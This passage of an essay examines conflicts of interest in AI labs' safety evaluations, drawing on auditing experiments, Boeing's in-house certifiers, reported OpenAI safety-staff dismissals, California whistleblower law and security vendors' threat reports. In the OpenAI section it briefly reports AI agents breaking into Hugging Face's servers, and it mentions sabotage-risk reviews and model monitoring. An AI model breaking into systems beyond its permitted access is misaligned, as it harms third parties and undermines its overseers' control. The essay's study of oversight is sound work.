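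Team pay is the closest of the three to a share in the company's success. But the arithmetic sheets had known answers, so anyone who reported a different score was either careless or lying. Safety researchers rarely have a known answer to check against. They must judge whether a test was hard enough or whether a worrying result was a fluke, and they can lean towards the profitable answer without knowingly lying. Pay could therefore plausibly affect safety judgments more than it affected the marking, though the experiment did not test this.

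More direct research on pay and auditing decisions has given mixed results. Balafoutas and colleagues cite work by Omar and Stewart, who found that pay tied to company performance affected auditors' objectivity while pay tied to individual performance did not. Other researchers have found that bonuses or share ownership had no effect on some decisions.

### Shares in an AI lab

AI labs pay their staff, including safety staff, heavily in equity. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that level, a researcher's shares may be worth far more than her salary, which is seldom true of an internal auditor's bonus.

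Equity also gives people a reason to avoid disasters, since an accident that ruined the company would ruin the shares. Which motive is stronger depends on the size and likelihood of the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher holds $3 million in shares. Delaying a launch to fix a safeguard would cut the share price by 2%, costing her $60,000. Launching without the fix carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the price, an expected loss of $15,000. If she considered only her shares, she would launch whenever the chance of an accident was below 4%. Harm to people outside the company would affect her decision only by lowering the share price.

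Going public strengthens the incentive. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press, fell below the offer price within a week, and by December 4 stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Employees of a newly listed company can see every day how news affects their savings. They commonly have to wait some months before they can sell, which gives them a particular reason to avoid bad news until then. OpenAI is also expected to go public, so its staff have a similar interest in how it looks to investors beforehand.

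No published study measures whether equity changes the judgments of AI safety staff. Such a study would be hard to do well because nearly everyone at a lab holds shares, so there are few colleagues without shares to compare them with. The auditing research gives reason to expect some effect in some people, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

Equity can also discourage former employees from criticising a company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI released former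 employees from the agreements. The threat may well have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since the company had no reason to take equity from former employees who kept quiet.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Boeing is a closer comparison than auditing, because some of its engineers judge the safety of its own aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new designs, delegates much of the checking to these employees through its Organization Designation Authorization program. They act for the regulator, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

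The scheme came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft disclosed an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifiers who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also documented several cases in which certifiers did not give the FAA information it should have had.

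A survey can't show that pressure caused any particular failure. Still, Boeing's certifiers had advantages that a lab's safety researchers lack. Their duty to the regulator was explicit, the FAA could inspect their work, and aviation had detailed written standards. A safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous can usually appeal only to her employer's framework.

Boeing later reorganised the certifiers' management to protect them from interference. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. The panel had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that managers could still punish a certifier through salary decisions and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first, and it thought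 this affected how well certifiers could do their work. It also heard employees question whether the company's safety reporting systems protected them from retaliation.

Even after two crashes, a criminal investigation and years of attention from Congress, the company still had some control over the pay and job security of the critics who were checking it. A lab that moved its safety team elsewhere on the organisation chart, but let product executives keep deciding bonuses and redundancies, would leave about the same part of the problem unfixed.

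### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

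OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later called this the result of a thorough investigation (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no specifics in public, but told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations.

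The three told a different story in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they made public on October 8, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
- Balesni said he heard in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
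- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it once she no longer needed it.

Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and said OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. In their letter, they urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and stay open to disagreement. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

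OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader's internal memo, which said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests their work with the evaluator was part of the complaint, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR.

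The public record doesn't settle who is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to sensitive information, especially after a security incident, and may be reluctant to publish details of personnel matters. The three have an obvious interest in defending their reputations. Both sides may also be partly right, since an employee can break a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

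No one has shown that OpenAI dismissed the three for reaching an adverse verdict on a model, or that their departure changed a release decision. The case is better evidence of what their former colleagues now have reason to fear. Staff who work with outside evaluators know that OpenAI dismissed one evaluator's main contact at the company, and that he says he was given no details of what he did wrong. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, a cautious employee who doesn't know what is allowed will share much less than the rules permit. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three by stating exactly what staff may share with evaluators.

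An earlier dismissal at OpenAI raised the same question. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 commentary by thezvi, relays the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo criticising the company's security. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired instead of warned because of the memo. This too is one side's account, but an employee deciding today whether to write such a memo would have to consider both episodes.

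### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some safety staff legal protection. It bars developers of the most computationally demanding models from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits a lab's safety team but excludes many of its engineers.

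To qualify, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee may report the matter to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

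If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding, and the developer, which holds the records, has to meet it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and bring reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

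SB 53 does not include outside evaluators such as METR in its list of people to whom an employee may report. If a researcher told one about a serious danger, other laws or her job description might protect her, but SB 53 would not clearly do so. It would protect her more clearly if she first reported the same concern to her manager in writing.

The labs' own policies fill some of the gaps. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that prohibits retaliation and provides an anonymous hotline. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework lets staff report breaches of the framework anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying it out. Reports about that executive's conduct go to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These promises can go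 further than the law, but the company can usually rewrite them.

Both the law and the policies work best when an employee has something definite to report and the employer's response is as visible as a dismissal. Much of a safety team's work is less clear-cut, such as deciding whether a model falls just above or just below a danger threshold. A researcher who keeps choosing the stricter answer may, after a year or two, get a smaller bonus and no longer be invited to planning meetings, and she would struggle to prove why.

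## Judging a product one helped to build

A safety researcher can be too lenient even if nobody threatens her and she owns no shares. She may have built the safeguard she is testing, or believe that the world will be better off if her company succeeds. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

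Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe two ways that arguing for a position could bias a person's later judgment of it. People who have argued for a position recall the arguments for it more easily than the arguments against. They also dislike having said one thing while believing another, and since they can't take back what they said, they change what they believe. An engineer who has spent months telling colleagues that her classifier will work may test it while thinking mostly of the reasons it should work.

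### Paid to be accurate, but still partisan

To find out whether people can drop a partisan role when they want to, Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent for each side. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their own side openly, then gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. The researchers asked them to make this estimate as impartially as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

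On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly by pay scheme. Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others hoped that their client would reward them with future business. Even agents on a flat fee favoured their client, though they gained nothing by it. This suggests that a safety team could still be biased if the lab took away its shares. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money.

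In another experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and some never met their clients. The two sides' private estimates still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. The agents were overconfident. 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

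Three dollars is a weak incentive, and none of these volunteers could lose a licence or face a lawsuit over a bad estimate. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that agents may simply have wanted to stay consistent with their public advice. They argue that working professionals would feel more pressure to be consistent, which seems right for a researcher who has defended a safeguard to her whole company.

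In an experiment reported in the same paper, 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Some imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Whether they worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's made no significant difference.

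An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

### Reporting a failure in one's own system

The volunteers had argued for a price but had not built anything. Accounting researchers have long worried about auditors who review their own work, and *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) is an early study of memory and bias in this setting. In a more recent experiment, which comes closer to a safety engineer's position, De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (*Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, 2011) asked 117 certified internal auditors in Australia about Tim, the fictional audit chief of a construction company.

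One of Tim's staff discovers a serious breakdown in the company's risk management procedures, which the external auditors are unlikely to notice. Company policy requires Tim to prepare a special report for the audit committee, but he could quietly fix the problem instead. In one version, Tim had only evaluated the procedures. In the other, he had championed the whole system, told the risk officer which procedures to adopt and insisted on some of the cheaper ones.

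The auditors rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The average was 7.19 when he had only evaluated the procedures and 5.17 when he had helped to set them up. The lower figure is close to the middle of the scale, so these auditors thought a colleague was only slightly more likely than not to follow company policy and report a failure in his own system. A stronger audit committee made no significant difference.

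De Zwaan and colleagues asked about Tim because people answer sensitive questions more frankly when the questions concern someone else. They therefore measured what auditors expect of one another rather than how auditors behave. Because the breakdown could affect the performance assessment of those involved, the lower rating may reflect fear more than self-deception, though the motive makes no difference to an outsider who never hears about the failure.

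### Auditors on opposite sides of a takeover

In several experiments, researchers assigned auditors to the buyer or the seller in a company takeover and asked them whether the target's unsold stock was obsolete. Obsolete stock lowers the company's value, so the buyer would like the answer to be yes and the seller would like it to be no.

Ahlawat and Lowe (2004) compared in-house internal auditors with outsourced ones. Burt's *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (2014) cites their work among several studies in which internal auditors' relationship with their organisation may have reduced their objectivity.

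Later experiments added external auditors. *Have Recent Reforms Improved Auditor Objectivity When Providing Non-Audit Services?* describes tests on 70 external and 69 internal auditors. Only the internal auditors' answers depended on which side they were advising. Bailey, Brody and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *The objectivity of accounting professionals based in India*. Internal auditors there were more likely to recommend writing down the value of the stock when they worked for the buyer, while tax professionals, like the external auditors, gave consistent answers.

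These results favour outsiders, but the Big Four auditors who were more lenient towards a company that had hired them were outsiders too. Working for a separate firm may help with some judgments and not others. External auditors also differ from internal ones in training and legal exposure, and either difference could explain why their judgments held steady in the takeover case. A lab that hires a testing company gets evaluators with a separate employer, but they may not have an external auditor's training or legal exposure.

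### The 12-month rule

The global standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors prohibit auditors from assessing specific activities they were previously responsible for. An auditor is presumed to lack objectivity if she gives assurance on anything she was responsible for within the previous 12 months.

The standards are less strict about advice. An audit department may give assurance on something it has advised on, but its head must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and must choose staff accordingly. If the head runs an activity, someone outside the department must oversee any assurance work on it.

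Whether someone can help build a product and still judge it independently depends mostly on who makes the decisions. In 2004 guidance on risk management, which de Zwaan and colleagues reproduce, the Institute let auditors coach managers and champion a new risk system as long as safeguards were in place. It told them not to set the company's appetite for risk, impose procedures or decide how to respond to a risk. Under the same rules, a tester at an AI lab could tell engineers which attacks got past a classifier and suggest improvements. But if she chose the fix or decided how many successful attacks were acceptable, she could not then certify the result.

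None of the experiments above tested whether a year is long enough for someone to become impartial about her own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company was releasing a new model every three to four months. At that pace, a 12-month bar would keep an engineer from judging the next three or four models. Her classifier might still be protecting the last of those models, so the bar would arguably need to run from the day the lab stopped using her work. Few people have the skills for this testing, so a lab that applied the rule strictly could run short of testers.

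### Builders and testers at Anthropic

Anthropic's own account of its Safeguards team shows how many jobs one team can hold. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team:

- writes the usage policy for Claude, the company's AI model
- works with the teams that train Claude on how it should behave
- builds defences, including classifiers
- tests new models before release, and assesses how well the safeguards perform against particular threats.

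The team therefore helps to set the standard, build the product and judge whether it meets the standard. Anthropic also uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in some of these tests, with human reviewers as an additional check.

This is self-review by the team, though not necessarily by each person, since one engineer could build a classifier and another could attack it. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes red-teamers who look for weaknesses that the teams under Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, then try to fix. But the ethics code for accountants also counts judging a colleague's earlier work as a self-review threat, with reason, since it is awkward to tell a close colleague that a year of her work has failed.

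Anthropic brings outsiders into part of the work. Specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety help test its policies, and government bodies and private companies help test for the most dangerous abilities. During the 2024 US election, work with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, showed that Claude might give voters outdated information, so Anthropic added a banner that sent them to better sources. Such partners can find problems that the team missed, but the company still decides whether a fix is good enough.

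By early 2024, Anthropic had also set up an internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, to look for ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed a company report on the risk that Claude might sabotage its users or developers, and Anthropic published the review. This arrangement separates the people who make the case for safety from those who challenge it. It does less to counter any bias from belief in the company's mission, which both groups are likely to share.

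### The argument for staying at the frontier

Many people join a safety-minded lab because they accept an argument for its existence. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, reports most of the steps as Amodei and his colleagues put them. Written out in full, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not a cautious one does.
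2. What the dangers are is an empirical question, so someone has to build powerful systems and study them.
3. Older and weaker models do not reveal all the dangers of the best ones, so a cautious lab must keep up with the leaders.
4. Keeping up costs a great deal. Amodei expected training a leading model to cost about $1 billion in 2024, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after that. The lab must therefore sell its models, or attract investors who expect it to.
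5. A lab that competes successfully while restraining itself puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

The conclusion is that a lab that cares about safety should build the most capable models it can and deploy them.

The fourth step, which links research to sales, is open to challenge. A lab can study a model without selling it, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it held back the first Claude for more testing. Amodei told Perrigo that he was open to government funding, which would weaken the link further. Critics also dispute the first and fifth steps, saying that a cautious lab's models add to the competitive pressure the lab claims to be responding to.

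A safety researcher who accepts all five steps of the argument will think that delaying a launch hurts safety, because the lab would lose revenue, influence and its place among the leaders. When a test result is ambiguous, the lenient reading will seem to her the responsible one. Since there is always a rival close behind, the argument favours launching every time, and she becomes an advocate for deployment even though nobody asked her to promote it.

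A safety team member's belief in the mission may be harder to guard against than money, because she knows that a bonus is a temptation but her belief feels like conscience. Moore and colleagues found that pay mattered less than which side people were on, and suggest that people may recognise the pull of money more easily than social pressure.

Hiring and company culture can strengthen the belief. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Kahn that the company's mission attracts a certain type of person. Her brother Dario explains the mission and strategy to all staff at regular meetings called Dario Vision Quests. Most organisations with a purpose do something similar, and these practices probably make people care more about safety. They also make a researcher's colleagues unlikely to notice a bias they share.

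Defenders of the argument can point to sacrifices Anthropic has made. About three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held Claude back, which Perrigo writes probably cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic also bound itself to a safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Amodei said his strategy would depend on what the research showed, and that if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, he would want to take very strong evidence of the danger to governments. On this view, a lab without powerful models would have no such evidence, and nobody would listen to it.

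The defenders also say that safety and sales conflict less than critics suppose. Amodei told Kahn that the two have "synergies" because businesses want models they can trust. Customers in finance and health care had pushed the software company Salesforce towards Anthropic for this reason.

The 2022 decision is evidence that people who hold this view can say no. But Anthropic had about 50 employees then. By late 2025 it had roughly 2,300, and far more revenue to lose. The appeal to customers covers only part of the problem. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps secrets. It has much less reason to pay for a three-month delay while researchers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the sort of decision where a safety team's independence matters most.

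### What builders know

There is still a good case for letting builders judge their own product, because they understand it best. The engineer who made a classifier knows which attacks worried her and which shortcuts she took. A less knowledgeable tester may try the wrong attacks, find nothing and report that the model is safe. This error can let a dangerous model through, just as bias can.

Builders can also act quickly on what they find. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so it built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

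Colleagues may tell an insider more, too. Burt argues that employees trust members of their own group and keep quiet with outsiders partly to protect the organisation. He therefore predicted that they would reveal more weaknesses, especially serious ones, to an internal auditor than to an external one. But insiders can't count on this. At WorldCom, staff kept their doubts about the false entries from the internal auditors.

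Insiders may not always be more lenient than outsiders. Burt cites an experiment by Stefaniak and others in which internal auditors were, if anything, less lenient than external auditors about a weakness in a company's controls. But Bedard and Graham studied records of real audits and found internal auditors more lenient.

Whether the builders' knowledge outweighs their bias depends on how large each is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has ten serious flaws. Its builders find eight but persuade themselves that three are not serious, so they report five. An outside team with little access finds four and reports them all, so the builders' report is more useful. If the outside team also gets the builders' notes and enough time with the model, it might find and report seven, and its report would then be more useful. The builders' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to have them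 search for flaws and share what they know, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which flaws matter.

Some outsiders also know nearly as much as the builders. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse to a worrying degree. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Although Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor, it judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models.

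The testers in this exercise had built similar systems but had no part in the ones they were judging. They may have had other motives, such as embarrassing a competitor, or going easy on it because it was about to publish a report on their own systems. The models were also already on sale, so neither company's testers had to tell the other company to call off a launch.

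## Security vendors' threat reports: which held up and which did not

Companies mostly keep the results of their audits and safety tests private. Security vendors publish some of their findings, so people can check years later which were right. Courts, regulators and rival firms have examined several of these reports closely. Some vendors were right even though all of them had something to gain from raising the alarm.

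### How a vendor makes a threat report

According to Guerrero-Saade, an investigation usually begins when a customer suspects a break-in and asks for help, or when a researcher finds a malicious program with no sign of where it came from. The researchers study the program and its servers, work out whom the attackers were targeting, and compare the results with earlier campaigns. They also collect indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other companies can load into their own security systems to look for the same intruder.

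The client gets the findings first. Other customers can pay for a version that hides the client's identity, and the public may get a free one. According to *A different cup of TI?*, a 2020 study of the threat intelligence market by Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, most vendors publish only a small fraction of their reports, as marketing, and leave out the indicators that subscribers receive.

The free report helps sell subscriptions, for which leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Buyers can't easily measure how well a security product works, so they have to judge it by the skill the vendor displays. Guerrero-Saade called the public release a "PR-coup".

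Commercial interests can influence which investigations a vendor publishes, what its analysts conclude and how the report is headlined. Guerrero-Saade complained that companies let their sales, marketing and public relations departments decide what to publish. He also thought that analysts presented hypotheses as facts and avoided conclusions that would make desirable customers uncomfortable. A vendor researcher who blogs at ramimac.me says that reports often present techniques documented years ago as discoveries and treat a handful of shared indicators as proof of who was responsible.

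### Who gets left out

Vendors can mislead the public with accurate reports if they publish only certain kinds. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centres. They examined how often vendors reported attacks on civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

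Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13%, discussed such an attack, and 22, about 4%, made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into people's phones and computers. Yet Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018. On October 1, 2018, it revealed that someone linked to the Saudi government had hacked the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Canada. Abdulaziz had been working on a social media campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered on October 2.

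Vendors also concentrated on certain attackers. When they blamed a government for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres blamed those three countries for six operations and other governments, including those of Ethiopia and Mexico, for eleven.

The reason is harder to establish, because a vendor mostly sees its own customers' networks and could miss attacks on charities without its marketing department deciding to leave them out. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive responding to the study in Cybersecurity Dive, said that a company sometimes has to concentrate on the area it knows, and that government bodies should fill the gap if society finds the coverage insufficient. The researchers also have an interest, since Deibert directs Citizen Lab. They acknowledge that independent centres are selective too, favouring civil society.

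Vendors can less easily claim ignorance of attacks on civil society by APT28, a hacking group that the US government has tied to Russian military intelligence. They were already following the group, and the first commercial report on it, which FireEye published in 2014, highlighted its interest in journalists. In one APT28 campaign that SecureWorks analysed in 2016, civil society made up 36% of the targets. But Maschmeyer and colleagues found that only 15 of 57 vendor reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

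Vendors' paid reports may cover attacks on civil society more fully than their public ones. Bouwman and colleagues found that civil society was the third most common target in the paid reports of two leading vendors, behind government and finance. If vendors tell only their subscribers about these attacks, marketing is the likelier explanation for the gap in public reports. But third place among 16 categories can still be a small share, and this category included international organisations, which may have more money than other civil society groups. Neither study compared the same vendor's paid and public reports.

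### Two leading vendors, few clues in common

Researchers rarely see paid threat intelligence, because it is expensive and the licences forbid sharing. Bouwman and colleagues got access when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market-leading vendors. They compared about 420,000 indicators that the vendors supplied between 2013 and 2018.

Both vendors said they were tracking 22 of the same hacking groups. For those groups, the average overlap between their indicators was only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for internet addresses. In a more recent set, indicators that both vendors found reached one vendor's customers an average of more than a month after the other's, though this comparison is based on only 44 cases.

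As an invented example of such a small overlap, suppose each vendor lists 500 indicators for a group and 40 appear on both lists. The overlap is about 4% of the combined 960, and the second vendor has found only 8% of what the first found. If they had searched independently, each would have found roughly 8% of everything the group used, or 500 out of about 6,250 indicators. Real vendors have different customers and sometimes learn from each other, so this gives only a rough idea of how much they miss.

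Both lists may be right, since each vendor may be describing a different part of the group's activity. But rivals often lack the data to check a vendor's claim, which weakens one of the main reasons for trusting this industry more than an AI lab. Checking is much easier when the vendor releases the malicious program itself, or a fingerprint that other firms can use to find their own copy.

Customers check paid threat intelligence less than one might expect given its price. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used it and found that they judged it mostly by informal means. They valued sources that saved their analysts time and worried much less about missed threats. A vendor that misses many threats could therefore keep its customers for years.

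### Mandiant names a Chinese army unit

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published *APT1: Exposing One of China's Cyber Espionage Units*. The firm claimed that a group it called APT1 had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006, and that the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai.

Governments and companies had accused China before, but Mandiant published far more evidence than usual. It traced the intruders' logins to Shanghai, described the computer settings they used, and profiled three of the people involved, one of whom called himself UglyGorilla. It also released more than 3,000 indicators that other companies could use to search their networks for the same group.

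Mandiant sold investigations of this kind of break-in, and the report made the company famous. FireEye bought it less than a year later for about $1 billion. China denied the accusation. Jeffrey Carr, a security writer, objected that Mandiant had not properly tested other explanations, such as a different Chinese organisation or another country's spies working through Shanghai.

In May 2014 a US grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking American companies and a trade union. Prosecutors identified one of them, Wang Dong, as UglyGorilla. This was strong support for Mandiant's attribution, because the FBI had investigated the intrusions itself and had no stake in Mandiant's sales. But the US government was in its own dispute with China over industrial spying, and no court has tried the charges.

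### CrowdStrike, right about the hack and wrong about the howitzers

The US Democratic National Committee (DNC) hired the security firm CrowdStrike in spring 2016 to investigate a break-in. In June CrowdStrike announced that two groups linked to Russian intelligence had separately broken into the DNC's network. One had been there since the previous summer, and the other, which CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear and other firms call APT28, had arrived in April.

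CrowdStrike's paying client, the DNC, had an obvious political reason to blame Russia for the hack, and the case brought CrowdStrike worldwide publicity. Critics also pointed out that the FBI never took the DNC's servers and worked from copies that CrowdStrike supplied. But CrowdStrike had published indicators of the intrusion, and rival firms, including Fidelis Cybersecurity and Mandiant, examined samples of the malware and agreed with its conclusion.

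In July 2018 the special counsel Robert Mueller obtained an indictment that named 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and described their work in detail that CrowdStrike could not have supplied from the DNC's network alone. As with Unit 61398, there has been no trial. CrowdStrike had been less certain about what the intruders took. Shawn Henry, a senior executive, told a House committee in December 2017 that the company had indications that data had left the network, but no direct evidence.

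Six months after the DNC announcement, CrowdStrike published a second report on Fancy Bear. A Ukrainian officer had written an Android app to help soldiers aim the D-30, a Soviet howitzer. CrowdStrike said that Fancy Bear had hidden malware in a copy of the app, and that the malware could have helped Russian forces locate the guns. In support, it wrote that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s in two years of war. It also argued that Fancy Bear was more likely to belong to the GRU because the attack was so useful to the Russian army.

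CrowdStrike took its figure for the losses from a pro-Russian blogger, who had drawn on data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. Ukraine's defence ministry denied the losses. The IISS told Voice of America that CrowdStrike had misread its data, because a drop in the number of guns listed did not mean that the enemy had destroyed them. In March 2017, three months after publication, CrowdStrike cut the estimate to between 15% and 20%, citing the IISS.

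CrowdStrike kept its claim about the infected app, but losses of that size gave much less reason to believe that the app had revealed the guns' positions. The firm was careless with military statistics, though it had been careful when analyzing the same hackers' malicious software. Few of its usual readers would have known enough about artillery to notice the mistake.

### Warnings sold with a remedy

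A vendor has a more direct interest when it charges the people it warns. In August 2014 Hold Security, a small American firm, announced that Russian criminals had collected 1.2 billion username and password combinations from 420,000 websites, and it offered a notification service for $120. Scientific American's *Crime Ring Revelation Reveals Cybersecurity Conflict of Interest* reports that the firm said only website owners and internet providers would have to pay, while individuals could check for free.

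Hold Security did not name the affected sites, citing confidentiality agreements. Jasper Graham, a former technical director at the US National Security Agency, said vendors normally at least break such data down by type, such as how much came from banks or social media. Hold Security withheld even that, so other researchers couldn't judge how serious the theft was. An outside expert who examined the database at the request of The New York Times judged it authentic. But a genuine list of passwords can still be old or mostly useless, and it was unclear whether anyone had used these to commit fraud.

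Scientific American compared security vendors to Wall Street's stock analysts. In the early 2000s regulators had cracked down on firms whose analysts recommended shares that their investment banking colleagues were paid to sell, but security vendors faced no similar rule.

Tiversa, a company in Pittsburgh, searched file-sharing networks for documents that companies had exposed by accident, and sold those companies help. In 2008 it found a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer. Tiversa told LabMD that the file was spreading and offered its services, but LabMD refused to buy them.

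Tiversa then passed the information to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, through another company it had set up. The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013. As evidence that the file had spread, Tiversa listed four internet addresses, none of them LabMD's, where it claimed to have found copies.

In May 2015 Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa analyst, testified under immunity that this list was false. He said he had found the file only on LabMD's computer, and that Robert Boback, Tiversa's chief executive, had told him to make it look as though the file had turned up elsewhere, including at addresses associated with known identity thieves. Boback denied this. The FTC's chief administrative judge believed Wallace, found Tiversa's evidence unreliable and dismissed the case that November.

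The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 because they considered exposing the file harmful in itself. A federal appeals court threw out their order two years later because it was too vague to enforce. LabMD had stopped testing patients' samples in early 2014. Tiversa was right that the file had been exposed, which may have made the rest of its warning easier to believe. The FTC relied for years on evidence that only Tiversa could have checked, and the truth emerged because an insider had left the company and agreed to testify.

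### A statistic without evidence

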